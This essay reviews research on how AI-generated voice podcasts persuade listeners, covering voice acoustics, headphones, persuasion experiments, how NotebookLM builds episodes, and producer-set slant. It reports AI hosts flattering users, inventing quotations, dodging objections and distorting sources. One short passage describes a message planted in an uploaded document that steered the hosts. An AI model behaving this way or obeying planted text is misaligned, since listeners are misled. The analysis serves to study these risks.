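Schroeder and Epley's later paper with Michael Kardas, *The Humanizing Voice* (2017), found that people thought someone they disagreed with was more thoughtful after hearing that person's views than after reading them. But people can find an opponent thoughtful and still vote the other way. Sensing a mind behind the words may make a source more credible, and credibility may help persuasion, but these experiments mostly concern the beginning of that process.

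In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) tested whether speakers could change minds through pitch, volume and other acoustic properties of speech. Across four experiments, speakers who tried to persuade with their voices influenced listeners' attitudes and choices. These speakers tended to speak louder and vary their volume more, which made them sound confident.

Speakers who tried to persuade through their vocal delivery remained persuasive even when listeners detected the attempt, because sounding confident didn't make them seem less sincere. This challenges the idea that persuasion knowledge protects people. A listener who recognises a sales pitch in the wording will often push back, but may not hold an energetic delivery against the seller.

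Van Zant and Berger's explanation is that a confident voice suggests that the speaker strongly endorses the position, which is some evidence that the position is right. With a human host, this inference is reasonable, though fallible. A presenter who feels unsure about the four million figure is more likely to hesitate over it than one who has checked it. A synthetic voice can sound equally sure of a figure from the audited accounts and one the model made up. Listeners who give its tone as much weight as a human host's will believe it more than they should.

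Sounding confident doesn't always make a speaker more persuasive, however. In *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion*, Vaughan-Johnston (2024) found that speakers sounded more confident when their pitch fell at the ends of sentences, but this made them more persuasive only in some circumstances. Among moderately attentive listeners, the falling pitch seems to have worked by making people think more about the message, which helps a speaker with strong arguments and does little for one with weak arguments. On this account, a confident voice can draw listeners' attention to the content as well as persuade them independently of it.

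### Headphones and loudspeakers

Podcast listeners often wear headphones, which deliver sound straight to the ears, so the voice seems to come from inside the listener's own head. With a loudspeaker, small differences in when the sound reaches each ear let the listener locate it. Lieberman, Schroeder and Amir (2022), in *A voice inside my head*, tested whether headphones make people feel closer to the person speaking, and whether that closeness makes them easier to persuade.

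These experiments suit this question well because they kept the recording the same and randomly assigned how each person heard it. In the first, 797 people used headphones or loudspeakers to listen to an actress playing a woman who described how the coronavirus had affected her family. They rated how physically near she felt and how much distance they sensed between themselves and her. Closeness averaged 4.65 out of 7 with headphones and 4.21 with loudspeakers, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations. People with headphones also said the woman seemed more familiar, though they had never heard her before.

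In the second experiment, 1,132 people heard a mother and daughter talk about being homeless. Headphones again increased closeness compared with loudspeakers, by 0.33 standard deviations. They also made the pair seem slightly warmer, by 0.15 standard deviations, but not significantly more competent. Headphones didn't affect generosity. Participants chose how much they would give away if they won a $25 lottery, and the average was $13.03 with headphones and $13.19 with loudspeakers.

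The third experiment measured persuasion. A woman told 697 listeners about the driver who ran a red light while on the phone and killed both her parents, and the recording ended with an appeal for safe driving. Listeners with headphones felt closer to her, by 0.21 standard deviations. Their estimates of how many Americans die each week in phone-related crashes were 0.16 higher, and their ratings of the danger were 0.14 higher, although the difference in danger ratings was only marginally significant before the researchers adjusted for people's earlier opinions. Headphones didn't affect whether listeners planned to warn friends and family or how much they liked the woman, though almost everyone liked her a great deal already.

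An effect of 0.16 is small and would put the average headphone listener at about the 56th percentile of loudspeaker listeners. People estimated the number of deaths on a scale from "much less than 50" to "much more than 50", and the true number at the time was 56, close to the middle. Both groups guessed too high on average, and the headphone group guessed higher than the loudspeaker group. In this case more persuasion meant more error, which is consistent with excess belief, even though the cause was a good one.

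It isn't certain why headphones have this effect. In a fourth experiment, with 819 people, Lieberman and colleagues processed the recording so that the voices seemed to move around the listener when played through headphones. Closeness was 4.77 for the unprocessed recording over headphones, 4.21 for the processed one, and 4.45 over loudspeakers. The lower score for the processed recording fits the idea that a voice feels intimate when it seems to come from inside the head. But listeners also thought the processed version sounded worse, and once the researchers allowed for sound quality, the difference between the two headphone groups was no longer statistically significant.

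All these recordings were of painful real-life stories. An AI host discussing hospital finance through headphones would presumably benefit from the same physical closeness, but perhaps less, because the topic is less emotional.

### Synthetic voices in conversation

In August 2024, OpenAI published an early persuasion test of AI speech in the system card for GPT-4o, a report on the model's abilities and risks. More than 3,800 people in American states without competitive Senate races took part. Some listened to a recorded political clip made by either the AI or a human, and others had a spoken conversation with one or the other. The AI clips shifted opinions 78% as much as the human clips, and the AI conversations 65% as much as the human conversations. OpenAI estimated the remaining effect a week later at 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips, both close to zero.

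These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the model is old and OpenAI has retired it. The comparison also didn't separate the voice from the script. The AI clips could have done worse because either one was less convincing, and the two faults have different remedies. A fair test of the voice would have had the human and the AI read the same words.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent experiment with a newer model, GPT-5, but far fewer people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, GPT-5 argued with participants about propositions such as "Social media are making people stupid". It persuaded people significantly more than a control conversation did, both in text and in audio. But only 24 people took part in audio and 32 in the comparable text condition, and the reported totals imply a control group of nine.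 The audio group could also read a transcript during the conversation. The experiment makes it likely that spoken AI can persuade, but gives little evidence about whether speech persuades better or worse than text.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, ran a much larger spoken experiment, with 616 people in Britain. Participants first placed themselves on an 11-point scale from 0 (feminism has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). A control group then recorded their opinions aloud. Everyone else talked for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, which spoke in a synthetic voice they could interrupt. Depending on the group, the researchers told the model to hold one position, told it to hold the opposite position, or didn't tell it which side to take. They never told it to persuade anyone.

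Relative to the control group, the AI assigned the view that feminism hadn't gone far enough moved people 0.96 points towards that view (95% confidence interval roughly 0.65 to 1.27). The AI assigned the opposite view moved people 0.38 points towards its side (0.14 to 0.62). The AI without an assigned position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough" (0.10 to 0.64). A model can therefore shift opinion without being instructed to, so a producer who gives an AI host only a topic can't assume the result will be neutral.

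The model was also sycophantic in between 87% and 98% of conversations in each group, as judged by a second AI system that the researchers checked against human coders. Sycophantic here means that the model kept affirming the person and avoided any real challenge. People in these conversations felt more agreement with the AI, enjoyed themselves more and rated it more persuasive, but sycophancy didn't predict how far they changed their minds.

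This seems to support the distinction between liking a speaker and believing one, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Flattery was not randomly assigned, and only about one conversation in ten lacked it, which left little to compare. The estimated effect of flattery was −0.05 points with a standard error of 0.25, which is compatible with an effect of nearly half a point in either direction. An effect that size would be larger than the whole shift the AI achieved when arguing that feminism had gone too far.

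Asking listeners whether a host convinced them is evidently a poor way to measure its effect on their opinions. People rated the AI as about equally persuasive whichever side it took, although it moved opinion more than twice as far on one side as on the other.

Frantzi and colleagues showed that an AI can change opinions by voice, but they didn't include a group who had the same conversation in text, which may have been just as persuasive. They tested a single topic, and because they measured opinions only straight after the conversation, it is unknown how long the shifts lasted.

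One experiment varied the voice while keeping the instructions the same. For *The Sound of Persuasion*, researchers at Brigham Young University had 4,300 people talk by phone with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their political views. The researchers randomly assigned each person an agent with a male- or female-sounding voice. Isolating the effect of voice is hard with human speakers, because men and women often argue differently as well as sounding different.

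Overall, the male and female voices were equally persuasive. But the female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clash with stereotypes about women, and the male voices had no equivalent disadvantage. An average difference of zero can therefore hide real effects of a voice on particular arguments. In the familiar format of one male and one female AI host, a producer who wanted to slant an episode could give each claim to the voice that listeners would resist least, and the transcript would still look balanced.

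### What a recording gives up

Most AI hosts can't hear the listener, so they can't respond as the AI in these conversations did. The best estimate of how much less persuasive this makes them comes from text. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Most participants discussed an issue with an AI that was trying to persuade them. Some instead read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model.

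Conversations were more persuasive than static messages by 2.94 percentage points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. These figures imply that static messages moved people by about 7 points and conversations by a little over 10. Static messages therefore achieved roughly two-thirds to seven-tenths of the effect of conversations, which is a large share for something people can read in about a minute.

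The comparison may also be unfair to recordings, because some of the advantage of conversation may come from its length. The conversations in these experiments lasted nine minutes on average, so people in them got far more material than the readers did. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a ten-minute episode contains about 1,500 words, more than seven times as many as the static message.

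The researchers counted checkable factual claims and found that strategies which produced more of them persuaded people more, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. If conversations contained ten more claims than the static messages, that could account for about 3 points, or most of the gap. This is a rough calculation, since the 0.3 figure comes from comparing strategies and an extra claim in a monologue may persuade less. An obvious experiment would be to compare a conversation with a recording of the same length and number of claims.

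Personal tailoring added very little to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and the reasons for it, or trained them on personal data. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. A recorded host that knows nothing about its audience may therefore lose less influence than one would think, and personalising a briefing may not make it much more politically persuasive.

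Answering someone's objections is different from knowing their age and party, and the experiment on feminism gives a hint of why it might matter. When the AI argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it engaged with the reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed with it. When it argued the opposite, it engaged with the reasons of only 25% of those who disagreed, changed the subject more often, and was less persuasive. The arguments themselves may have been worse, so the dodging may not be the cause. But a recorded host can't answer a listener's objection unless the scriptwriter anticipated it.

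Conversation also keeps people's attention, because someone who has to reply can't easily let their mind wander. A podcast keeps playing even when no one is listening.

### Quantity, speed and time

The strongest text results show AI outperforming skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study covered 18,978 conversations in which people discussed British policy or a charity with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The AI changed opinions by 8.2 percentage points more than members of the public, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

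The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The researchers then coached the debaters with the help of the AI that had beaten them, and limited a version of the AI to human speed and length. The difference between the coached debaters and the limited AI was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

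People rated the slowed AI as more human-like, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, yet it persuaded them less. This should temper worries about friendly AI voices, because a persuader that seems more human can easily be less persuasive if it makes fewer claims. Every "right" and "exactly" in a two-host chat takes up time when the hosts could have given another fact about the hospital. Banter would have to build a good deal of trust to make up for the missing facts.

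An AI host can deliver as many claims in a podcast episode of normal length as the persuasive chatbot did in a conversation, since speech isn't limited to the speed at which a person types. Over a typical conversation, the full-speed AI wrote around 1,900 words, which a host could read aloud in about 13 minutes. The slowed AI wrote about 350, or a little over two minutes of speech. It is less clear whether listeners can absorb that many claims, given the older finding that people understand difficult material best in writing. Readers can skim a dense paragraph and return to the important line, but most people don't rewind a podcast to check a number.

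People also don't seem to notice when the claims are false. In the same 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had made things up. If readers couldn't tell with the text in front of them, we have little reason to expect listeners to do better.

These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI also raised much more money for charity on the day than the canvassers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

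An AI host comes back, however, as a single conversation in an experiment doesn't. Suppose one episode a month moves a listener by 2 points, and 40% of whatever has built up survives until the next. The total would level off at

2 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 3.3 points.

More frequent episodes would raise that ceiling because less of the effect would fade between them. But this assumes that each episode works as well as the one before, which nobody has shown. Listeners who have heard the case for closing the hospital five times may be bored of it, and those who have already changed their minds have less room to shift further.

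Repetition could also build the kind of relationship these experiments leave out. All the human persuaders in the 2026 study were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom an audience already knows and trusts. A radio presenter who has hosted a breakfast show for ten years is one such persuader. But that presenter would have no special advantage over an AI host that listeners trusted just as much, so it is important to find out whether listeners come to trust AI hosts to that degree.

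## How an AI host is made, and where its slant is set

The software turns the hospital story into an episode by writing a script and then performing it. In NotebookLM, the user presses one button and hears only the finished episode. Google renamed the product Gemini Notebook in July 2026 (Woodward, 2026, *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*), but most tests of its hosts predate the change.

### From a document to a script

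*NotebookLM's automatically generated podcasts are surprisingly effective* (Willison, 2024) quotes an interview in which Steven Johnson, the editorial director of Google Labs, described how the software makes a podcast. It writes and revises an outline, then writes a detailed script, critiques it and revises it. It adds the banter, the pauses and the "like"s last. Johnson thought this last stage crucial "because you cannot listen to two robots talking to each other".

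Google hasn't published the details, but other developers have built similar systems and described how they work. Ju, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MoonCast*, found that a language model asked to write a script straight from a document tended to produce a vague one that left out a lot. They had it write a briefing first, covering the main topics, key citations and difficult terms. The model then turned the briefing into a conversation between a host, who controls the pace, and a guest, who explains the material. *PodAgent* (2025) describes a system that divides the work among software agents acting as a host, a guest and a writer.

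The script therefore provides the first cue of human company, because somebody seems to be asking questions on the listener's behalf. Google chose dialogue after trying other formats. Raiza Martin, then NotebookLM's product lead, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *Google NotebookLM's Raiza Martin and Jason Spielman on Creating Delightful AI Podcast* that the team also tried a monologue, but people responded to the dialogue because they recognised it as a podcast.

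Two voices can also make a claim seem better supported than it is. If one human presenter says the hospital can't go on losing four million pounds a year and a second agrees, the agreement is some evidence for the claim, because the second might have known better and objected. When one model writes both parts, the agreement adds no evidence.

The most common giveaway in these scripts is repetition. *TRILOGUE* (2026), which built a set of spoken dialogues for testing fact-checking software, used a model to turn articles into conversations between two hosts and needed extra rules to reduce repeated openings and stock podcast phrases. Someone who hears a single episode won't notice the repetition, though a daily listener might.

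### Adding the "um"s

Researchers use the word "disfluency" for an "um", a restart or an interruption. *AI Spontaneities?*, a post on a linguistics blog, objects to the word because fluent speakers do these things all the time, often to communicate something. Software adds the "um" to a finished script, so an AI host's hesitation over the four million figure doesn't indicate that the figure is uncertain.

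Ju and colleagues measured how much the additions matter. They had a language model remove spontaneous details, such as "um", from the transcripts of seven Chinese podcasts with two speakers each, then add new ones. The same speech system read every version aloud, and five people rated how spontaneous each sounded. The cleaned scripts averaged 3.21, the scripts with artificial details 4.03, and the original transcripts 4.16, so the artificial details restored most of the perceived spontaneity lost in cleaning. The real recordings scored 4.73.

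The raters also found the version with artificial "um"s easier to understand than the clean one. The speech model had learned from transcripts of real talk, and it performed worse on tidy prose. There were only five raters, and they judged how the audio sounded, not whether they trusted it.

Timing matters as well. *OSynth* (2026), a project that generates artificial meetings for testing AI, works out each change of speaker from a simple quantity:

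gap = start of the new speaker's turn − end of the previous speaker's turn

The software draws each gap between turns at random from a distribution fitted to real conversations. A positive gap is a pause and a negative one is an overlap. People usually interrupt because they are excited or impatient, but an AI host interrupts when the gap drawn is negative. Separate programs place each "mm-hm" and "right".

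### Giving the script two voices

MoonCast's speech model treats sound much as a language model treats text. It cuts audio into slices of a fiftieth of a second and represents each slice with a code, so five minutes of talk becomes 15,000 codes. After training on a very large amount of recorded speech, it can predict the codes for a new script, given three to ten seconds of each speaker's voice. Other models then convert the codes into sound.

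MoonCast generates the whole conversation as one sequence, so the tone of a reply can depend on the remark before it. A simpler method is to generate each turn separately and join the pieces. In English, MoonCast's episodes scored 4.63 for spontaneity, against 3.58 for a comparison version that used the simpler method. The difference in Chinese was smaller, 4.25 against 3.85.

Google's early Audio Overviews relied on a comparable model. *Pushing the frontiers of audio generation* (Borsos, Sharifi and Tagliasacchi, 2024) reports that the model was trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, then refined on a much smaller set of unscripted conversations between voice actors, including their "umm"s and "aah"s. This taught it to switch speakers reliably and pause in realistic places. It could produce two minutes of dialogue in under three seconds. Google has since replaced that model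 with audio generation built into Gemini, its main family of AI models, according to The Decoder's *Google expands "Audio Overviews" to 75 languages using Gemini-based audio production*.

Developers can also copy a particular pair of hosts. *FireRedTTS-2* (2025) trained a speech model on about 50 hours of talk by one male and one female podcast host, and the model matched their distinctive styles.

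The remaining faults come partly from the techniques that make the voices lifelike. In "climate change um and its impact", the "um" could come from the speaker or from the other person responding, and this ambiguity sometimes led MoonCast to give a line to the wrong voice. More randomness made the speech sound more spontaneous but produced more of these errors. MoonCast also left out most throat-clearing, because transcripts don't record it. Google's current help page, *Generate Audio Overview in Gemini Notebook*, still warns of random speaker switches and of a third voice appearing.

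A subtler sign is that the two hosts are barely distinct as characters. Rettberg ran NotebookLM episodes through a transcription service that usually tells speakers apart well, but it couldn't separate the hosts. Across 20 episodes, the two voices spoke for almost exactly the same amount of time and swapped the roles of explainer and questioner more or less at random.

### What a blank page revealed

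Rettberg generated 20 episodes from a blank PDF to find out how much of an episode comes from the document and how much would be there anyway.

Most of the episodes sounded convincing, but in a few the template was noticeable. In one, a host announced that the topic was missing and that the show was awaiting its source material. Later the other host read out what seems to have been an instruction to include a surprising detail, instead of giving one. In another episode the model followed that instruction by inventing a quotation about a "conduit" that "must remain obscured", and a host responded, "Chills, right?" The template seems to be roughly an excited opening, a few topics joined by stock phrases, and a closing invitation to stay curious.

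The hosts' modesty is also part of the format. They often say "I think", "you know" and "might be", and Rettberg describes them as confident without being arrogant. This is attractive in a presenter, and in a human it is often a sign of honesty. But when the hosts discussed the blank page, one of them reminded listeners that the document was "offering one particular perspective". Because the hosts gave this caution even when the document had no content, it can't help listeners judge how far to trust one that does.

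Rettberg also uploaded an 1817 chemistry textbook written as a conversation, in which a teacher, Mrs B., bluntly tells a pupil to forget what she has learned about the four elements. The AI hosts called the book "mind blowing". Across all the episodes, they asked many questions about the sources but never disputed a claim in them. So in the hospital story, if the uploaded article says that closure is the only option, the hosts will probably treat that as settled, in a tone that suggests they have thought it over.

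### Slant that nobody intends

An episode can mislead even when everyone involved means well, as the hosts' treatment of foreign material shows. Rettberg gave NotebookLM the papers for a faculty board meeting at the University of Bergen, in Norway. The hosts spoke of applicants "from here in the US and internationally". They also described the university's income as a pie chart with a big slice for student fees and a smaller one for government funding, although public universities in Norway charge European students no tuition and get most of their money from the government.

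A language model fills gaps in a source with whatever usually goes with that kind of text, and in its training data universities usually charge fees. Nobody at Google decided to misinform people about Norwegian higher education, but the effect is still a slant because it pushes in one direction. A listener who believed the episode might conclude that the faculty needed to attract more paying students. An episode about a British hospital could go wrong in the same way if the hosts discussed its four million pound loss as though the hospital were a private business with bills to collect.

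All the hosts Rettberg heard spoke Standard American English. When they quoted a blog post written in African American Vernacular English, they reworded the quotations in Standard American English. Google now offers Audio Overviews in more than 80 languages, so a Norwegian can hear about Bergen in Norwegian, but a model can make American assumptions in any language.

The political scientist Henry Farrell noticed a different slant in an episode about his own newsletter. A reader's comment on Language Log's *AI triumphs… and also fails* quotes his description. Farrell had argued that replacing sanctions with tariffs would be a disaster. The hosts presented this as an argument *for* replacing them, on the familiar grounds that sanctions hurt ordinary citizens. Farrell thought that in every error in the episode, the model had replaced an unusual argument with a commonplace one.

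This is one author's complaint about one five-minute show, but it fits what happened to the Norwegian budget. It also suggests that people with unconventional arguments would lose out, because the hosts would repeatedly present more conventional arguments in place of theirs. Errors that favour the conventional view would not cancel out over many episodes the way random errors partly would.

Some of the slant comes from choices that Google made for sensible reasons. Johnson says in Scientific American's *Will AI Audio Replace Podcasts?* that the instructions behind the show tell the model to pick out the most interesting things in the source. The interesting parts of a document aren't always the important ones. The linguist Emily Bender listened to an episode about one of her papers and found that the hosts exaggerated the importance of a small case study. Even if every statement in such an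 episode is true, the listener could come away with the wrong idea of the paper.

Google also chose the cheerful tone deliberately. It wanted the hosts to sound like a great radio show, and they use that tone by default for all material, whether or not it is appropriate. When Willison uploaded his biography, he got more than ten minutes of praise, which "made my British toes curl with embarrassment". That is harmless when the subject is a blogger, but a plan to close a hospital, written by the people who propose it, would presumably get the same enthusiasm.

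### Four versions of one nomination

A producer can slant a show by choosing its sources, adding instructions that listeners never hear, leaving things out, or having the hosts disagree and then reach the conclusion the producer wants. In November 2024, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested how selected sources and instructions, including instructions to leave a subject out, could change a show. It reported the results in Columbia Journalism Review's *Plotting with Podcasts* (2024).

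The subject was Donald Trump's nomination of Matt Gaetz as attorney general. Gaetz, who had faced investigations into alleged sexual misconduct and drug use, withdrew eight days later. Tow collected articles published on the day of the announcement by seven mainstream outlets and five conservative-leaning ones. It made one episode from each set with no further guidance, then another from each set with instructions to favour Gaetz.

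| Version | Articles | Instructions | The investigations | The nominee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainstream | None | Discussed extensively | A controversial choice, praised mainly by Trump and some Republican legislators |
| 2 | Conservative-leaning | None | Mentioned briefly | A threat to the "deep state" whose nomination delighted Trump's supporters |
| 3 | Mainstream | Favourable | Mentioned without explaining the allegations | A "disruptor" with the experience and determination the job needed |
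| 4 | Conservative-leaning | Favourable | One inquiry raised and dismissed, with no mention of sexual misconduct | A man of "bold action" with a "nuanced approach" |

The first two versions differ only in their sources, and this changed how much listeners heard about the investigations. But version two repeatedly named Breitbart and other outlets, so anyone who knew their politics could take their slant into account.

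Version three is more worrying because it used the same articles as version one. A host began by listing ABC, the Associated Press, CNN and the rest, which made the show sound well researched. A listener who checked would have found that those outlets had covered the story, but the episode didn't reveal the instruction. Naming sources is normally good practice, but here it made the slant harder to see.

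Version four, by contrast, hid its sources. It also contained the clearest case of staged disagreement, although Tow hadn't asked for any. One host brought up the House ethics investigation "hanging over his head", and the other immediately replied that it was "no longer a factor". The hosts also dismissed "pushback" as something anyone who departs from the status quo would face. Because a friendly voice raised the objection on listeners' behalf and seemed satisfied with the answer, they had less reason to pursue it. Human talk shows do this too, although a human co-host can refuse to accept the answer.

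Disagreement also makes for livelier audio. Latent Space's *How NotebookLM Was Made*, an interview with the product lead and an engineer, promises to explain "why disagreement makes for great podcasts". So a listener can't treat an argument between the hosts as a sign of balance or manipulation, because the format calls for some disagreement anyway.

The instructions didn't give Tow complete control. Version three compared Gaetz with Robert F. Kennedy, in the spirit of the request, but also brought up John Mitchell, the attorney general implicated in Watergate, as a cautionary tale. It ran nearly eight minutes longer than version one, even though Tow had excluded a subject.

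Tow made only one episode of each version, so some of the differences between them could be due to chance. Rettberg's 20 episodes differed a great deal even though all were made from the same blank page. Tow's two favourable versions also had opposite instructions about naming their sources. Several episodes per version would have separated these effects. Still, chance is unlikely to explain why an episode about Gaetz never mentions sexual misconduct, since Tow had told the software to avoid the subject.

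The bigger limitation is that Tow measured content, not its effect on listeners. The journalists judged version four "even more persuasive", but they did not compare anyone's opinion of Gaetz before and after listening. Someone who followed the news that week might have noticed the omission and trusted the show less.

Tow then published version four as a podcast. A free service created the feed in minutes, and the episode was ready on Spotify within 15 minutes. Tow labelled it as research and disclosed the sources and instructions, but neither service required disclosure that AI had made it. A producer who wanted to deceive people could leave the sources and instructions in the notebook. Publication also adds one last cue of human company, since the show now has a title and appears in the same app as shows made by people.

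### What Google promises and what users can check

When Google launched Audio Overviews, it warned that the discussions were "not a comprehensive or objective view of a topic" and reflected only the uploaded sources, as The Media Leader's *Google's Audio Overview can create podcasts. We put it to the test* reported. The current help page says Google designed them to be "an objective reflection of your source content" rather than the hosts' opinions.

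These statements are compatible, although the second sounds more reassuring. A show that objectively reflects five partisan articles will be partisan, so version two of the Gaetz episode arguably kept the promise. Version three broke it, because the hosts gave a rosier account than the articles did. The Norwegian episode also broke it, even though no one had asked for anything unusual. Martin's description of the product is also hard to reconcile with the word "objective". She told Sequoia Capital that the hosts' personas take "editorial liberty" with the material, and she regarded this as central to the show.

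The hosts may have been instructed to stay neutral. One user got them to discuss how their show worked, and they mentioned keeping a neutral stance on controversial topics. But this is weak evidence, because hosts that can invent a quotation from an empty file can also invent their own instructions.

In September 2024, users could only generate the standard two-host chat. They can now choose the length, language and format, including a formal debate or a critique. Those two formats may get the hosts to raise objections, which they otherwise never do, but only if the user selects them. Users can also write a custom prompt, which helps propagandists as much as honest users.

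Google has also made the custom prompt behind an episode easier to find. It says a menu beside the audio in the notebook shows the prompt. Sharing an episode by link requires sharing the notebook too, so recipients can look at the sources. Neither feature helps people who hear a downloaded copy, and Google provides a download button. Borsos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Google was adding SynthID, an inaudible watermark, to audio from its speech models. A watermark can survive a download, but it shows only that AI made the voices, so an honest summary and version four would carry the same mark.

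Johnson has suggested using the text features for facts as a simpler safeguard. These features cite their sources, and Google believes they are more accurate. Johnson called the audio more entertaining and "a little bit looser".

### When the person who asked for the show is the one misled

The people who ran the Gaetz test knew about the slant because they had set it themselves. But someone who asks for a show can also be unaware of its slant. Suppose a resident who wants to understand the hospital closure uploads three reports, two of them paid for by a property developer who hopes to buy the site. Even if the resident gives no unusual instructions, the episode will reflect the developer's case, and the host will seem to have no stake in it.

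People are probably less suspicious of a show they made themselves. Martin observed that Audio Overviews are "very personal" and that people feel they made them for their own use. Their persuasion knowledge is unlikely to protect them, because nobody seems to be trying to persuade them. The source reports might have carried a funder's logo, but a chatty summary can easily leave it out.

Text in a source can also change how the hosts behave, as well as what they talk about. Willison describes a user who, as a joke, planted a message for the hosts in an uploaded document. The hosts accepted it as true and spent the episode in distress at learning that they were AI. Newer models may be harder to steer this way, but a planted message about hospital finance would be much harder to notice than the hosts' distress.

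The risk grows when users stop reading their sources before they upload them. *Google just made NotebookLM a lot more useful with its biggest upgrade* (Sood, 2026) reports that a June 2026 update lets the software help build the collection from a question, though users still control what goes in. Two months later, Google's *Automatically add sources to your Gemini Notebooks in Workspace Studio* (2026) announced that business users could have web pages and files added by a recurring workflow. A resident who set this up for news about the hospital could get a new episode every week from pages they had never opened. Anyone wanting to influence that resident would only need to publish something the workflow picks up.

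## Whether listeners believe and bond with AI hosts

Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands ran two experiments to test whether slanted NotebookLM podcasts change what listeners think. The podcasts seem to have shifted some opinions in both experiments, but it is much less clear that podcasts persuade better than other ways of presenting the same material. Neither experiment measured whether listeners grew attached to the hosts. The evidence on attachment comes mostly from people who talked with chatbots, and only some of it applies to hosts that can't hear the listener.

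### Podcasts, summaries and search results

The first experiment in *How do AI-generated Podcasts Influence the Opinions of Users on Debated Topics?* (Junjie Wang, 2025, not the Wang who studied Father Coughlin) involved 324 Americans. Each received information about two disputed questions, such as whether obesity is a disease or whether abortion should be legal. Depending on their group, they got a page of ten search results, a written AI summary or an AI podcast. Each format had a supportive, an opposing and a neutral version. Participants rated their agreement on a seven-point scale before and after.

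The average participant spent 602 seconds on the podcast, compared with 67 on the summary and 43 on the page of search results. But opinions moved by similar amounts, on average 0.94 points after a podcast, 0.90 after a summary and 0.82 after search results, counting movement in either direction. In all three formats, people tended to move the way the material leaned. So the podcasts did persuade, but apparently no better than the summaries.

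Wang found no significant difference between the formats in the main test (p = 0.524), but this test could easily have missed one. It counted movement towards a statement as positive and movement away from it as negative. If podcasts doubled the effect of every slant, the larger gains from supportive episodes and the larger losses from opposing ones would mostly cancel out. Wang also ran a better test, of whether the slant mattered more in podcasts than in the other formats, and again found no significant difference (p = 0.688).

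Podcasts may still have a modest advantage. Opinions changed in 56% of podcast sessions, compared with 47% for search results and 46% for summaries. With about 190 sessions per format, a gap this size could plausibly be due to chance.

The summaries are the fairest comparison with the podcasts, because NotebookLM wrote them from the same sources and with similar instructions. The search pages all listed five results on each side of the question and differed only in their order, so a one-sided podcast probably contained less of the opposing case than a one-sided search page did. That would have made the podcast more persuasive regardless of how the hosts sounded.

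### Does it matter which comes first?

Many people will come across both formats, for example by hearing an episode about the hospital closure and then looking it up. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From SERPs to Sound*, tested whether the order matters. They recruited about 550 Americans and analysed the 483 who seemed to have paid attention. Some heard a podcast and then saw a search engine results page (SERP), while the others did the reverse.

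Each participant got one of six topics, with the same slant in both formats. Mobile phone radiation, social networks and obesity were moderately controversial. The other three topics were immigration, carrying guns without a permit, and abortion. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from −3 to +3 at the start, between the two formats and at the end. Two of the researchers also rated the slant of all 18 podcasts, and their ratings agreed closely.

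The paper's headline finding is that people changed their attitudes more when the podcast came first. The evidence is a coefficient of −0.376 for seeing the search page first (95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.03). But the statistical model breaks each person's attitude down roughly like this:

attitude = starting attitude + change after the first format + change after the second format

The order of the formats has a separate coefficient for each of these three parts, and −0.376 is the one for the starting attitude. People who were about to see the search page first already agreed less with the statements. The order can't have caused this difference, since nobody had seen or heard anything yet, so it was presumably an accident of random assignment. It was also small (d = −0.10). The coefficients for the order's effect on attitude *change* were not significant.

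The final outcomes were nearly the same too. In the podcast-first group, 17.7% had switched sides, against 15.4% of the search-first group, a difference of six people. About 41% of each group ended where they had started. Everyone had used both formats by then, so these figures can show whether the order mattered but not which format is more persuasive.

Some other results in the paper make a better case for podcasts. Wang and colleagues calculated how far people moved after a slanted version, compared with people who got the neutral version at the same stage. Grouping the results by format gives this table:

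| Format and position | Supportive slant | Opposing slant |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast, heard first | +0.64 | −0.44 |
| Podcast, heard second | +0.17 | −0.51 |
| Search page, seen first | −0.16 | +0.35 |
| Search page, seen second | −0.28 | −0.17 |

The podcasts moved people toward the slant in all four comparisons, while the search pages did so in only one. If the +0.64 figure is right, a supportive podcast would move a neutral listener about two-thirds of the way to "somewhat supporting".

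That figure is very uncertain, however, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 1.25. The only other interval in the table that excludes zero is for the opposing podcast heard second (−0.93 to −0.12). Neither result would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for eight comparisons. The supportive search page seen first had an interval of −0.58 to 0.29, so it may have had a small effect in the expected direction. In the full model, the effect of the first-stage slant did not differ significantly by format.

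The contrast is also partly due to the search pages, which mostly moved people away from the pages' slant, even though similar pages in the first experiment had moved people towards it. The podcasts again focused on one side's sources while the search pages listed both sides, so the voices may have had little to do with the difference.

Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in how easily people were swayed between those who knew more about AI and those who knew less. Knowledge may still help people resist, because the analysis measured movement towards the statement without separating supportive material from opposing material. If knowledgeable people resisted both, the effects would have cancelled out.

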